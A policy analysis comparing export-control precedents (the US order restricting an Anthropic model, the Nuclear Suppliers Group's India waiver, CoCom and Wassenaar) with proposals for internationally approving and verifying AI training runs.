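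Because the statutes differ, the second ruling did not overturn the first, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The June order came a little over three months after the Pentagon's decision against Anthropic, under the same administration. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, writing of Anthropic's expulsion from the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move." His remark doesn't show that he had any part in the order. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation concerned the Pentagon's decision, not the Commerce Department's.

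The claim that Commerce was also punishing Anthropic is therefore an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. The warning came from Amazon, an investor that stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. The government lifted the order fairly quickly, after Anthropic changed its safeguards. The quarrel may still have made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances or give it more time. The published documents could not show this subtler kind of politics.

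### Who may use a model and which job may run

Tech Policy Press describes the result as a de facto licensing regime for American AI models. The order governed who could use two finished models, whereas a workload approval authority would decide which jobs could run. Anthropic remained free to train a larger successor, and it could have run Fable for any user it knew to be American, whatever that user asked for. In practice, the order still stopped all customer use of Fable because Anthropic could not separate permitted users from forbidden ones.

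The government's voluntary review scheme comes closer to approval in advance. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can give officials access to a new model up to 30 days before its release and work with them to choose its first users. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The letter to Anthropic came ten days after the order. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

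## The Nuclear Suppliers Group: exceptions for favoured states

In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its most important condition, although the group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. The United States obtained this exemption even though the group can change its guidelines only if every member agrees. That requirement should make it much harder for one government to favour a friendly state than it is under American licensing policy, which a president can change alone.

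### What the group requires of buyers

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States. In 1975, seven supplier governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, describes the group's two sets of guidelines. Part 1 covers items made specially for nuclear use and sets conditions that the buyer's government must meet. Part 2 covers dual-use items, such as certain valves, pumps and lasers, and lists questions for licensing officers to consider, including whether the item suits its declared use and whether the buyer has a history of secret procurement.

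The main condition in Part 1 dates from 1992. Members may sell these items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear activities, known as full-scope safeguards. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, so India is a non-nuclear-weapon state despite its weapons. India never joined the treaty and would not open its weapons programme to inspectors. The 1992 condition therefore shut India, Pakistan and Israel out of most nuclear trade without naming them.

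According to the group's own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), almost all the licences its members have refused were for countries with uninspected nuclear programmes. If so, members have mostly refused licences where the risk was higher.

The group cannot enforce its guidelines. Nobody checks whether members apply them correctly, and a member can still approve a dual-use sale that another member has refused, after consulting that member.

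The 1992 condition also has two exceptions, for exports essential to a reactor's safety and for supply agreements made before the condition existed. Russia claimed both exceptions for fuel and equipment it exported to India between the late 1990s and 2007. Other members objected that the earlier agreement contained no concrete promise to supply and that Russia had not given enough evidence of a safety risk, but they could not overrule Russia.

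### The bargain between Washington and New Delhi

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush promised India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, that he would work for full cooperation on civil nuclear energy. In return, India would separate its civil facilities from its military ones, open the civil ones to the IAEA and bring its export controls into line with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines.

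*Nonproliferation Policy Crossroads* (Warburg 2012), which draws on interviews with participants, finds that the main motives for the deal were strategic. Bush's advisers saw India as a democratic counterweight to China, and the United States wanted allies in South Asia after the attacks of September 2001. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice later denied that China was the main reason. Business mattered too, and lobbyists told Congress that the deal would bring $150 billion in sales and 27,000 American jobs. *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes* (Sood 2018), written for an Indian think tank, rejects the commercial explanation and argues that both governments wanted to change their whole relationship.

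On either account, the United States made the offer for reasons other than India having become a safer buyer. When Rice defended the deal before the Senate in 2006, she listed its arms control benefits last among her reasons. Warburg reports that the administration left its own non-proliferation experts out of key meetings or outnumbered them there.

### Three days in Vienna

The group first discussed the exemption for India in late August 2008 and did not agree. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the objections. They wanted trade to end if India tested another nuclear weapon. They also wanted a ban on selling India the technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, which can produce material for bombs as well as reactors. India insisted on an exemption without these conditions.

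The members met again on 4 September. Srivastava (2008), in *NSG Waiver for India*, reports that seven governments were still holding out at the end of the first day. On the second day, India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated that India would continue its voluntary moratorium on testing and would not pass enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. By the early hours of the third day, only Austria and Ireland were still resisting, and China was calling for another round of talks.

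Bush then phoned China's president, Hu Jintao, who had earlier declined a call from Singh, according to Sood. The Chinese delegation stayed away from the final session, and on 6 September the group approved the waiver by consensus.

Warburg cites Rice's memoir for her night of telephone calls to foreign governments. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* quotes an anonymous diplomat who told Reuters that many delegates "felt pressured to some extent into a decision by the Americans" and that the result met with complete silence. Neither account describes a specific threat. But the objectors gave up their main demands in return for slight changes to the text and a speech that restated existing Indian positions, so pressure explains the outcome better than persuasion.

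The United States had one substantive argument. The group was already negotiating tighter rules on enrichment and reprocessing, and American diplomats could say the new rules would probably exclude India anyway.

Every member had a veto, but a member that used it alone against the United States would have suffered for it. Even China did not want other governments to see it as the only country blocking the decision. Ireland had the same formal power as the United States under the consensus rule, but was less able to bear the consequences of using it.

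### The final text and a future nuclear test

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver lists the paragraphs of its guidelines that no longer apply to India. It lets members sell India nuclear and dual-use items for peaceful purposes in civil facilities under IAEA inspection. The rest of the guidelines still apply, and members must tell one another which nuclear exports to India they have approved.

The text also lists India's commitments. India agreed to separate its civil and military facilities, accept inspections of the civil ones, and adopt an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. It also promised to follow the group's guidelines and to support talks on a treaty to end the production of material for bombs.

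The testing moratorium appears in this list, but the text specifies no consequence if India breaks it. Any member may call a meeting if it thinks circumstances require one. Because the group acts by consensus, a single supplier with reactors to sell could then block a joint decision to stop trade, just as any one government could have prevented the trade from starting before 6 September. New Zealand declared that after a test "this exemption will become null and void", and Japan and Ireland issued similar statements, but these were national expectations and did not bind anyone else.

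Individual governments can still stop their own sales. American law requires the United States to do so if India conducts a nuclear test, unless the president intervenes.

### Was India a safer buyer?

Supporters of the waiver argue that it extended inspections. Srivastava counted 14 of India's 22 operating power reactors under permanent inspection and expected such inspection to cover about 90% of all facilities as India built more. India had also passed a law in 2005 against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and aligned its export controls with the group's. India cannot join the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state and was not going to disarm, so supporters saw little point in waiting for full-scope safeguards.

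Warburg replies that partial inspection offers little protection when a weapons programme continues at uninspected sites. He compares this approach to limiting a household's machine guns to the attic and the basement. India's uninspected facilities could produce enough material for an estimated 50 bombs a year. India was also short of uranium, so imported fuel for its civil reactors could free its own uranium for weapons. This objection is powerful because it would hold even if India never diverted any imported fuel.

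Critics also doubt that India gave up much. The arms control expert Robert Einhorn, whom Bano cites, said in 2005 that most of India's pledges reaffirmed positions it already held. In 2004, a year before the bargain, the UN Security Council had required all states to adopt effective export controls.

The 1992 condition was a test of the user, because it required a country to have all its nuclear activity under inspection. For India, the waiver replaced this with a test of the use, which requires only that a particular facility be civil and under inspection. A test of use is weaker when the buyer's civil and military programmes need the same scarce material.

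There was still a security reason to treat India better than some other countries outside the treaty. The administration told Congress that India had never shared weapons technology, while the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had helped Iran and North Korea. But India already had that record when the United States was keeping it out of nuclear trade. The main change was in what the US government wanted from India, which makes the waiver a fairly clear case of politicization. Warburg thinks that closer relations with India were worth some harm to non-proliferation, but that American negotiators conceded too much in their hurry to finish before Bush left office.

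The commercial benefits went mostly to non-American firms. By 2012 French and Russian firms had signed nuclear contracts in India, while American companies, deterred by a 2010 Indian law on liability for nuclear accidents, had not completed a single reactor sale. India repealed the law in December 2025, according to India Gazette's *India needs green bonds, blended finance and export credit support*. In August 2026 The Express Tribune's *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* reported that the government intended to open the industry to private and foreign investors.

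### How the general rule survived

The 1992 condition is still in the guidelines. The group calls it "a uniform standard of supply" in its 2026 account, published by the IAEA, and promised a "common, non-discriminatory standard" in slides it presented to treaty members that May (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). The IAEA-published account also describes the Indian exemption, so the standard is uniform for every country except India.

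A named exception suited the United States better than the alternatives. Abolishing the condition would have weakened its demand that Iran and North Korea accept full inspection. If the group had instead written criteria for any country outside the treaty, Pakistan or Israel might have qualified. Because the waiver names India, another country cannot earn the same treatment by copying India's conduct. It needs a sponsor powerful enough to obtain a separate waiver for it.

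The order of decisions helped the deal win approval. Bush made his promise to Singh before the group or Congress had approved anything, so both had to consider the diplomatic damage of refusing. The administration then sought a waiver from the group before asking Congress for final approval. Once the waiver had passed, members of Congress who disliked the terms faced the argument that French and Russian firms would take the business if they voted no. Bush submitted the agreement on 10 September, and Congress approved it by 1 October. Congress had set itself a 30-day waiting period in 2006, but its leaders agreed to skip it.

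### China's reactors in Pakistan

When China joined the group in 2004, it announced that it would keep supplying Pakistan's nuclear programme under an earlier agreement. The projects included a second reactor then under construction at Chashma, in Punjab. China relied on the exception for agreements older than the 1992 condition, an argument known as grandfathering. According to Reitmann, other members objected that the document China cited was not a supply agreement.

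China later claimed that the same exception covered more reactors. According to Sood, it signed agreements for two more at Chashma in 2009, and in 2013 it announced a fifth there and two in Karachi. The exception was for agreements made before 1992, so it is hard to see how it covered one signed in 2009, but the group could only accept the sales.

| Period | Sales | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s to 2007 | Russia to India | Reactor safety and an earlier agreement |
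| From 2004 | China to Pakistan | An earlier agreement |
| From 2008 | Any member to India | The waiver |
| From 2009 | China to Pakistan, further reactors | The same earlier agreement |

China would probably have sold Pakistan the reactors without the waiver, although Sood argues that the waiver emboldened it to announce the new projects, and the timing is consistent with that. China had been helping Pakistan's nuclear programme since the 1970s and had strategic reasons to continue. It had already stretched the exception in 2004, a year before Bush made his promise, and Russia had done so even earlier. China also kept using its grandfathering argument as its legal ground and did not cite the waiver.

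The waiver made the sales harder to oppose. American officials had to object to reactors for one country outside the treaty after winning permission to sell them to another. They could reply that the United States had asked the group openly and accepted conditions, whereas China had reinterpreted an old exception to suit itself. The procedures did differ, but that probably did not impress Pakistan, which had asked Washington for a similar exemption before turning to China for reactors.

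Iran also used India's treatment as an excuse. Within ten days of Bush's promise in 2005, an Iranian official complained of an American double standard, and Iranian negotiators later cited the deal when they resisted UN sanctions. But Iran's dispute with the inspectors had other causes. The waiver's clearest direct effect was on the group's own members. About a dozen of them had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with India by 2018.

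### The tightening of 2011

In 2011 the group finally agreed on new rules for enrichment and reprocessing technology. Under the 1978 guidelines, suppliers were only expected to "exercise restraint". According to World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*, buyers now had to belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept an Additional Protocol or a similar arrangement. The text published by the IAEA (2011) also excludes countries in serious breach of their inspection agreements.

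Indian newspapers and opposition parties complained that the group had taken back part of the waiver. Legally it had not, because the waiver left sensitive exports to India subject to the ordinary guidelines, which members were free to tighten. Those who had objected in 2008 thus got one of their two main demands three years later, through a general rule that excludes India without naming it. They never got their other demand, an automatic end to trade after a nuclear test.

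### India's membership bid

The waiver allowed India to buy from the group's members but did not make India a member. India applied to join in May 2016, and Pakistan applied about a week later. *No decision on India's NSG membership* (World Nuclear News, 2016) reported that the group's meeting in Seoul that June ended without a decision on India, and that members agreed only to keep discussing how countries outside the treaty might take part.

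China led the opposition. It wanted the group to agree on a formula for all countries outside the treaty before considering individual applicants. Such a formula is better in principle than a named exception, because it would treat like cases alike. Sood considers China's position a pretext for denying India recognition as a responsible nuclear power. The two explanations are compatible, since a government can use a sound principle for a political purpose. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Switzerland and Turkey also had reservations.

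The group officially considers treaty membership when admitting states but does not strictly require it, and earlier entrants benefited from that flexibility. France and Japan helped found the group before they joined the treaty. Argentina joined the group in 1994 and the treaty a year later. China itself promised to follow the guidelines only once the group had admitted it.

Vetoes on membership can have even less to do with security. In 2015 Italy blocked India from joining the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missile exports, because it was angry that India was prosecuting two Italian marines over the shooting of two fishermen. The two governments settled the dispute, and India joined in June 2016.

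The Nuclear Suppliers Group was still deadlocked over India in 2026. That June, Slovakia promised a "constructive approach" to India's membership, according to The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. The dispute has not stopped the group's technical work, whereas Russia has used its veto over control lists in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Tropepi (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, reported that members had agreed changes to the nuclear group's lists after each annual meeting from 2023 to 2025. But Reitmann warns that rival members now share less information, which makes it easier for a buyer to try one supplier after another.

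India loses little trade by staying outside the group, because the waiver remains in force. Membership would give it standing and a vote. Because the group decides by consensus, India could then block Pakistan's application and any joint decision to stop nuclear trade with India after another Indian nuclear test.

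## CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement: what a veto does

CoCom coordinated the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc and China. Any member could block a change to its lists or an individual sale by another member's company, whereas members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group cannot block one another's reactor sales. CoCom's veto over individual sales makes it the nearest precedent for an international authority that would approve AI jobs one at a time. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dropped that veto but still requires consensus to change its lists. Russia has used the consensus rule to block additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

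### How CoCom reviewed a sale

CoCom rested on a gentlemen's agreement and could not punish a member. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), a study for Congress, describes its three lists, which covered weapons, nuclear items, and dual-use industrial items such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment. Members argued about the industrial list but rarely about the other two.

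A West German company that wanted to sell a listed computer to a Soviet factory applied first to its own government. If the government supported the sale, it asked CoCom for a one-time exception, and the other members studied the request at home. American officials, for example, considered the computer's specifications, the buyer, the declared use and whether the Soviet Union could get a similar machine elsewhere. Delegates met every week in Paris, and all of them had to agree. They had 18 days to decide, with an automatic two-week extension. After that, the West German government could allow further extensions a week at a time.

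A refusal was not legally binding. While members were drafting the exceptions procedure, the American delegate accepted that each country had a sovereign right to make its own final decision, according to minutes the CIA later released. But he warned that breaches of unanimity could endanger the whole system. In CoCom's first 30 years, members cited their national interest and exported despite an objection only about a dozen times. Governments more often kept a difficult case away from the committee and settled it privately at a high level, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

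CoCom also depended on exporters to report their sales and on governments to submit them. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, written in the early 1980s and released in 2008, calls this dependence perhaps the greatest limit on CoCom's effectiveness.

### Who used the veto

CoCom approved most of what it considered. The Office of Technology Assessment's figures for 1974 to 1977 show how unevenly the refusals fell.

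| Year | All requests | American requests | All refusals | Refusals of American requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 12 | 0 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 22 | 0 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 36 | 0 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 31 | 0 |
| Total | 5,322 | 2,241 | 101 | 0 |

American companies made 42% of the requests, and none of theirs were refused. In 1977 the United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* also concludes that the United States used its veto more than any other member.

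This looks like favouritism, but the American requests may have been safer on average than those from more liberal governments. The United States had the longest and strictest national control list, and its officials applied the same criteria to American companies' requests before sending them to Paris. There were many American requests because computers dominated the exceptions and American companies led the world in making computers. CoCom kept its files secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether favouritism or screening explains the pattern.

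The refusals probably understate the veto's effect. In 1976 governments withdrew 36 requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million in sales that CoCom approved that year. Only about $1 million of the withdrawn sales were American. Some buyers may have changed their minds, but a government that expected an objection could also withdraw its request to avoid a recorded refusal.

Members could also block a sale by waiting, and the United States missed the deadlines more often than any other member. GAO examined 76 requests that other members submitted in 1977. It found that American officials reserved their opinion more often and for longer than other governments, and that the American delegates in Paris often could not explain why. Some officials in Washington did not know the deadlines existed.

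Allies accused the United States of holding up their sales to help its own companies. But by 1979, more Europeans were blaming its complicated procedures, which also hurt American exporters. Getting CoCom's approval added an average of 40 days to most American cases.

### The allies' complaints

French officials described how a CoCom member could use its veto for commercial advantage. If only Japan made an advanced product, another member could object to its export until that member's own companies had caught up, and then drop the objection. Any system that lets competitors judge each other's sales creates this temptation. CoCom's procedure also gave competitors useful information, because the smaller governments had few technical experts and asked industry advisers to assess export requests. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987),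 officials removed commercial secrets from the files first, but the practice still made other members suspicious.

The best-known dispute was over a $600 million nuclear power plant that the West German company Kraftwerk Union hoped to build at Kaliningrad. The United States and Britain objected in January 1975 because the Soviet Union had not agreed to let international inspectors into its nuclear facilities. West Germany replied that the Soviet Union already had the technology, which was a strong answer because Soviet engineers had been building bombs since 1949. The West German government abandoned the project in March 1976, officially because of a disagreement over supplying electricity to West Berlin.

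Many Europeans thought the American objection was the real reason for the cancellation. They also suspected that Washington was protecting Westinghouse, an American competitor reportedly interested in the Soviet deal. But a CoCom ruling against the plant would have made it harder for Westinghouse to sell reactors to the Soviet Union, so that motive does not explain the objection very well.

On its visits to Europe and Asia, the National Academies' panel looked for evidence that the United States was using the exceptions process for unfair commercial advantage, and found none. The panel was advising Americans on American policy, but it criticised that policy freely elsewhere, so its finding deserves some weight. The suspicion did harm even if it was unfounded, because allies who doubted American motives were less inclined to enforce the controls.

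There is better evidence that foreign policy influenced CoCom. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its allies to stop granting exceptions for items under the general embargo on the Soviet Union. It also proposed banning turnkey projects (in which a supplier hands over a complete working plant) worth more than $100 million. After Poland imposed martial law, the United States tried to add oil and gas equipment to the list. The panel saw the last two proposals as attempts to punish Soviet behaviour, and the allies mostly resisted such initiatives.

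Ending the exceptions is harder to classify. A computer that was safe to sell to a Soviet hospital in 1979 was no more dangerous a year later. But CoCom's members had learned something from the invasion about how the Soviet Union might use its army, so they had a reason to reassess the user.

The unanimity rule also restrained the United States. In 1962 it proposed that its allies stop selling wide steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline, and it took the proposal to NATO because it knew Britain would not agree to it in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel signed contracts, while Britain, Italy and Japan remained free to sell. The embargo delayed the pipeline by about a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to make more of its own pipe.

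The unanimity rule therefore helped different countries at different stages. Britain could keep steel pipe off the list because adding an item required everyone's agreement. Once an item was listed, the strictest member had the advantage because it could block both exceptions and removal. The National Academies' panel wanted to keep unanimity for additions but relax it for removals. It argued that members who had lost faith in a control would otherwise pretend to support it and enforce it carelessly.

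### Whether CoCom slowed the Soviet Union

A National Academies panel judged in *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* that the Soviet Union was about five to ten years behind the West in most dual-use technology and was not catching up. CoCom's defenders credit it with some of that gap, and ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked".

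The Soviet Union's behaviour suggests that the controls worked. In 1981 a KGB officer codenamed Farewell gave France documents about the Soviet programme for acquiring Western technology. Soviet officials estimated that about 70% of the items they had obtained were under export controls. This shows that the controls did not stop every acquisition, but also that the Soviet Union went to great trouble to get things it could not simply buy. It also lobbied hard against the controls, and Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, considers this lobbying perhaps the strongest indirect evidence that they worked.

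The sceptics have better evidence about the causes of the Soviet lag. Merton cites a 1986 CIA report that put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind the American one. The CIA considered export controls only "possibly" a factor and blamed bad management more. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) points out that the gap persisted after the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and after it tightened them about ten years later. If the controls had been the main obstacle, the gap should have narrowed in the 1970s.

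Soviet organisations also struggled to use what they bought. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found that 85% of design offices were still copying drawings by hand onto tracing paper.

Photocopiers are a poor test of a strategic embargo, though. The National Academies' panel thought that a few production machines could matter a great deal, because each could make a lot of other equipment. It mentioned precision grinders for ball bearings, which the Soviet Union had bought legally. Later, in the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair, Japanese machine tools worth only $17 million were sold to the Soviet Union in breach of the controls and helped it make quieter submarine propellers. CoCom probably did the most good by delaying purchases of this kind of equipment, and much less by controlling a long list of ordinary computers and components.

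### How Wassenaar removed the veto over sales

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. A year earlier, the American and Russian presidents had agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's history, *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Governments agreed on the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 1995. It includes Russia and has no official target.

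Under Wassenaar, each government decides its own exporters' licences, so no member can hold up a competitor's order in another member state. This solved CoCom's worst problem. The West German computer company would need permission only from its own government, and if that government refused for political reasons, it would harm only its own exporters. Members also exchange information about certain sales, which NTI says was partly meant to reduce suspicion that restrictions were protectionist.

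The drawback is that Wassenaar members can reach opposite decisions about the same buyer. If Japan refuses to sell a machine tool to a factory because it suspects a missile programme, the factory can order a similar tool from Italy, and Japan can't prevent the sale. Under CoCom, any member could have blocked it, but under Wassenaar the buyer needs only one willing government. A politically motivated refusal therefore does less harm than it did under CoCom, but a mistaken or politically motivated approval does more.

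### What Russia has blocked

SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a Russian veto prevented several additions to Wassenaar's lists. Wassenaar's deliberations are confidential, so the best guide to what Russia blocked is what other members later controlled without Russia, including quantum computers, advanced semiconductors and the equipment for making them. NTI reports that the members' annual decision-making meeting, the plenary, noted in 2024 that governments had acted nationally on quantum computing because Wassenaar's members could not agree.

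Russia does not appear to have publicly explained its individual vetoes. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Russia's general aims, which are to "ensure that the WA is not directed against it" and to block proposals that could "harm its economic or security interests".

This is a rational position for Russia. Its army is fighting a war, other members want to keep advanced technology from it, and no government would willingly help write a list of things it may not buy. But a control on quantum computers now depends on the consent of one of its likely targets, not only on how dangerous the computers are. CoCom never had this problem because the Soviet Union was not a member.

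Russia also appears to be blocking new members. Montenegro began seeking membership about ten years ago and says that it meets every formal condition. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) reported that a Montenegrin government document blames Russia for the delay. The Russian embassy did not respond when Radio Free Europe asked about Montenegro. The European Commission says that one member has blocked Albania's accession, without saying which. A military analyst says that Serbia is also waiting.

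Keeping Montenegro out has no obvious security benefit, because another government with good export controls would make diversion harder. The most likely explanation is that relations between the two countries have been poor since Montenegro moved towards NATO, which it joined in 2017. However, almost all the evidence comes from the Montenegrin side.

Wassenaar has kept working on less controversial matters. At the December 2025 plenary, members revised entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. These changes are useful, but most clarify or update existing entries. The chair's only comment on membership was that members had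 "reviewed the progress" of current applications. The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026, and Wassenaar had not announced any results by 5 December.

### Controls outside Wassenaar

In 2024 several members, including France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Japan, stopped waiting for Russia's agreement and introduced or expanded national controls, many of them on quantum computing and semiconductors. In September the United States added similar controls on 24 technologies, with a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent ones. Eleven countries qualified for at least some of the technologies. They had no formal body or vote, but each had a commercial reason to copy the others' controls.

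The European Union had a particular problem because goods move freely between its member states. If France controlled a quantum component and a neighbouring country did not, a company could send it there and export it without a licence. In May 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia*, EU ministers called for a way to adopt controls that Russia had blocked, and Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, warned about such loopholes.

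The EU's common list normally follows the lists agreed by Wassenaar and the other export control groups. In September 2025 the European Commission added items that EU governments had endorsed but these groups could not agree on unanimously (University of Liège, 2025). The new items covered quantum technology, semiconductors and advanced computing, among other fields. In its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission (2025) argued that it could add controls that member states had committed to within Wassenaar, even though they were not yet on Wassenaar's list. On this reading, other members can still commit themselves to a control that Russia stops Wassenaar from adopting.

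The Commission did the same in 2026. Its latest update, which took effect on 20 November, covers more chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) and AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). The EU also publishes its members' national lists, so that one country can require a licence for an item that another has listed.

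Some officials and industry groups have considered going further and creating a "Wassenaar minus one" that excludes Russia. Expelling Russia is unrealistic because Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure and CSIS expects that all 42 members, including Russia, would have to agree. Members could leave and start a new group, but many national laws refer to Wassenaar's lists. Other countries might also refuse to follow, leaving what CSIS calls a "minus several". CSIS reports that experts favour licence exceptions like the American one, which avoid both problems.

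### Security or alignment

The members acting without Russia may be working together because they take security more seriously, or only because they share the same allies. The new controls look like security measures, and many came from proposals that experts had already discussed in Wassenaar. EU listings also apply to exports to every destination outside the EU, including the United States, although officials can still treat applications differently depending on the destination. The American exception depends on whether a country has equivalent controls, which affects the risk that goods will be diverted to someone else. South Korea, a close American ally, was not among the first eleven countries to qualify, so an alliance was not enough.

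The eleven countries were Japan, Australia and nine in Europe, all friendly to the United States. European governments worry that a formal new group would openly target China and damage their trade with it. They also want to be sure that its controls would not favour American companies, much the same complaint their predecessors made about CoCom. Excluding Russia removes one government's conflict of interest but leaves the commercial rivalry among the rest.

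Alignment can also change quickly. SIPRI found that Western arms embargoes on Russia became less coordinated in 2025 because American policy had changed, although Russia was no less dangerous. That December, the United States and several partners announced the Pax Silica declaration to secure the supply of AI technology and chips (Digital Policy Alert, 2025). The declaration suggests a different basis for cooperation. It covers supply chains as well as export controls, and its partners include Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, none of which belongs to Wassenaar.

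The American licence exception could provide a clearer test. India belongs to Wassenaar but is not a treaty ally of the United States. If India adopted equivalent controls on quantum computers and enforced them well, a group concerned mainly with security would have little reason to deny it the exemption France receives.

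## What carries over to approving AI jobs

No authority has yet approved AI jobs one at a time, so the licensing record supports only inferences about how approval would go. The most complete design to test against that record is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. They cite CoCom, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the American chip controls as precedents for the agreement's rules on chip sales, but caution that a precedent shows only that governments can set up such a system, not that it will work.

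### Who approves a run under the draft agreement

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft would put the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council whose decisions must be unanimous. A technical body would run the system day to day, and either government could veto its decisions. Other countries could join the agreement but would have no vote unless the two founders gave them a seat on the council.

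The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for smaller runs above 10²². It also forbids anyone to use more than 10²³ FLOP to further train a model that predates the agreement. All but small groups of chips would be kept in monitored facilities.

Suppose a company in Brazil wants to train a translation model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The Brazilian government must report the run to the technical body before it starts and give the body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both at the data centre, must then approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

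The draft gives two specific grounds for refusal, an unlisted technique and insufficient access to the data. But it also lets either inspector "withhold approval or require modifications" without limiting the reasons. In several respects, the Brazilian company would have less protection than an American exporter has on paper.

| | American export licence | Training run under the draft |
|---|---|---|
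| Time limit for a decision | 90 days, with exceptions | None |
| Effect of a reviewer's silence | No objection, after 30 days | The run cannot start |
| Reasons for a refusal | In writing, with the legal basis | No requirement |
| Appeal by the applicant | To the under secretary who runs BIS | None |

The company's only recourse is through its government. Brazil could raise a concern with China, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If that failed, Brazil could ask the Executive Council to help settle the matter. But the council acts by consensus, so China would have to agree that its own inspector had been wrong.

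Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration and leave many details to annexes, so negotiators could still add deadlines and a duty to give reasons. They think superhuman AI could kill everyone, and a mistaken refusal does little harm compared with that. But they set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models trained with less compute, using 2025 methods, to be safe. If they are right, a political refusal within the approval band would usually block harmless work.

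### Checking a job and deciding whether to allow it

Most technical research on these agreements is about whether developers are telling the truth about their AI jobs. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven would station inspectors at data centres, but only four would require approval before training.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), when a developer declares a job, inspectors need to confirm that the model came from the process described and has the properties the rules require. They also need to confirm that known data centres are not running undeclared jobs and that nobody is hiding a data centre. The paper describes six largely independent ways to make these checks, from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programmes. It leaves open how to write good rules and which organisations should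 do the checking.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) also explicitly sets aside the question of which workloads to allow. It proposes tapping every cable between a data centre and the outside world and recording a digital fingerprint of the traffic. An auditor could later pick fingerprints at random and demand the data behind them, which a secure facility would check without showing it to the auditor. If a developer had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing this.

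Other researchers are trying to tell training from inference, a distinction the draft depends on because it lets companies keep running existing models. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings from sensors already built into the chips. Its test set includes 93 training jobs, 59 of which the researchers disguised. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current the chips draw.

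If all these methods worked perfectly, the two inspectors in Brazil would know that the job was the declared size, used listed techniques and trained on the declared documents. They would still have to decide whether the resulting model could be dangerous. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what a model will be able to do, but nobody can confidently predict that. The earlier MIRI study *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* used size as a stand-in because the field understands AI safety too poorly to discuss approving runs based on a developer's safety argument.

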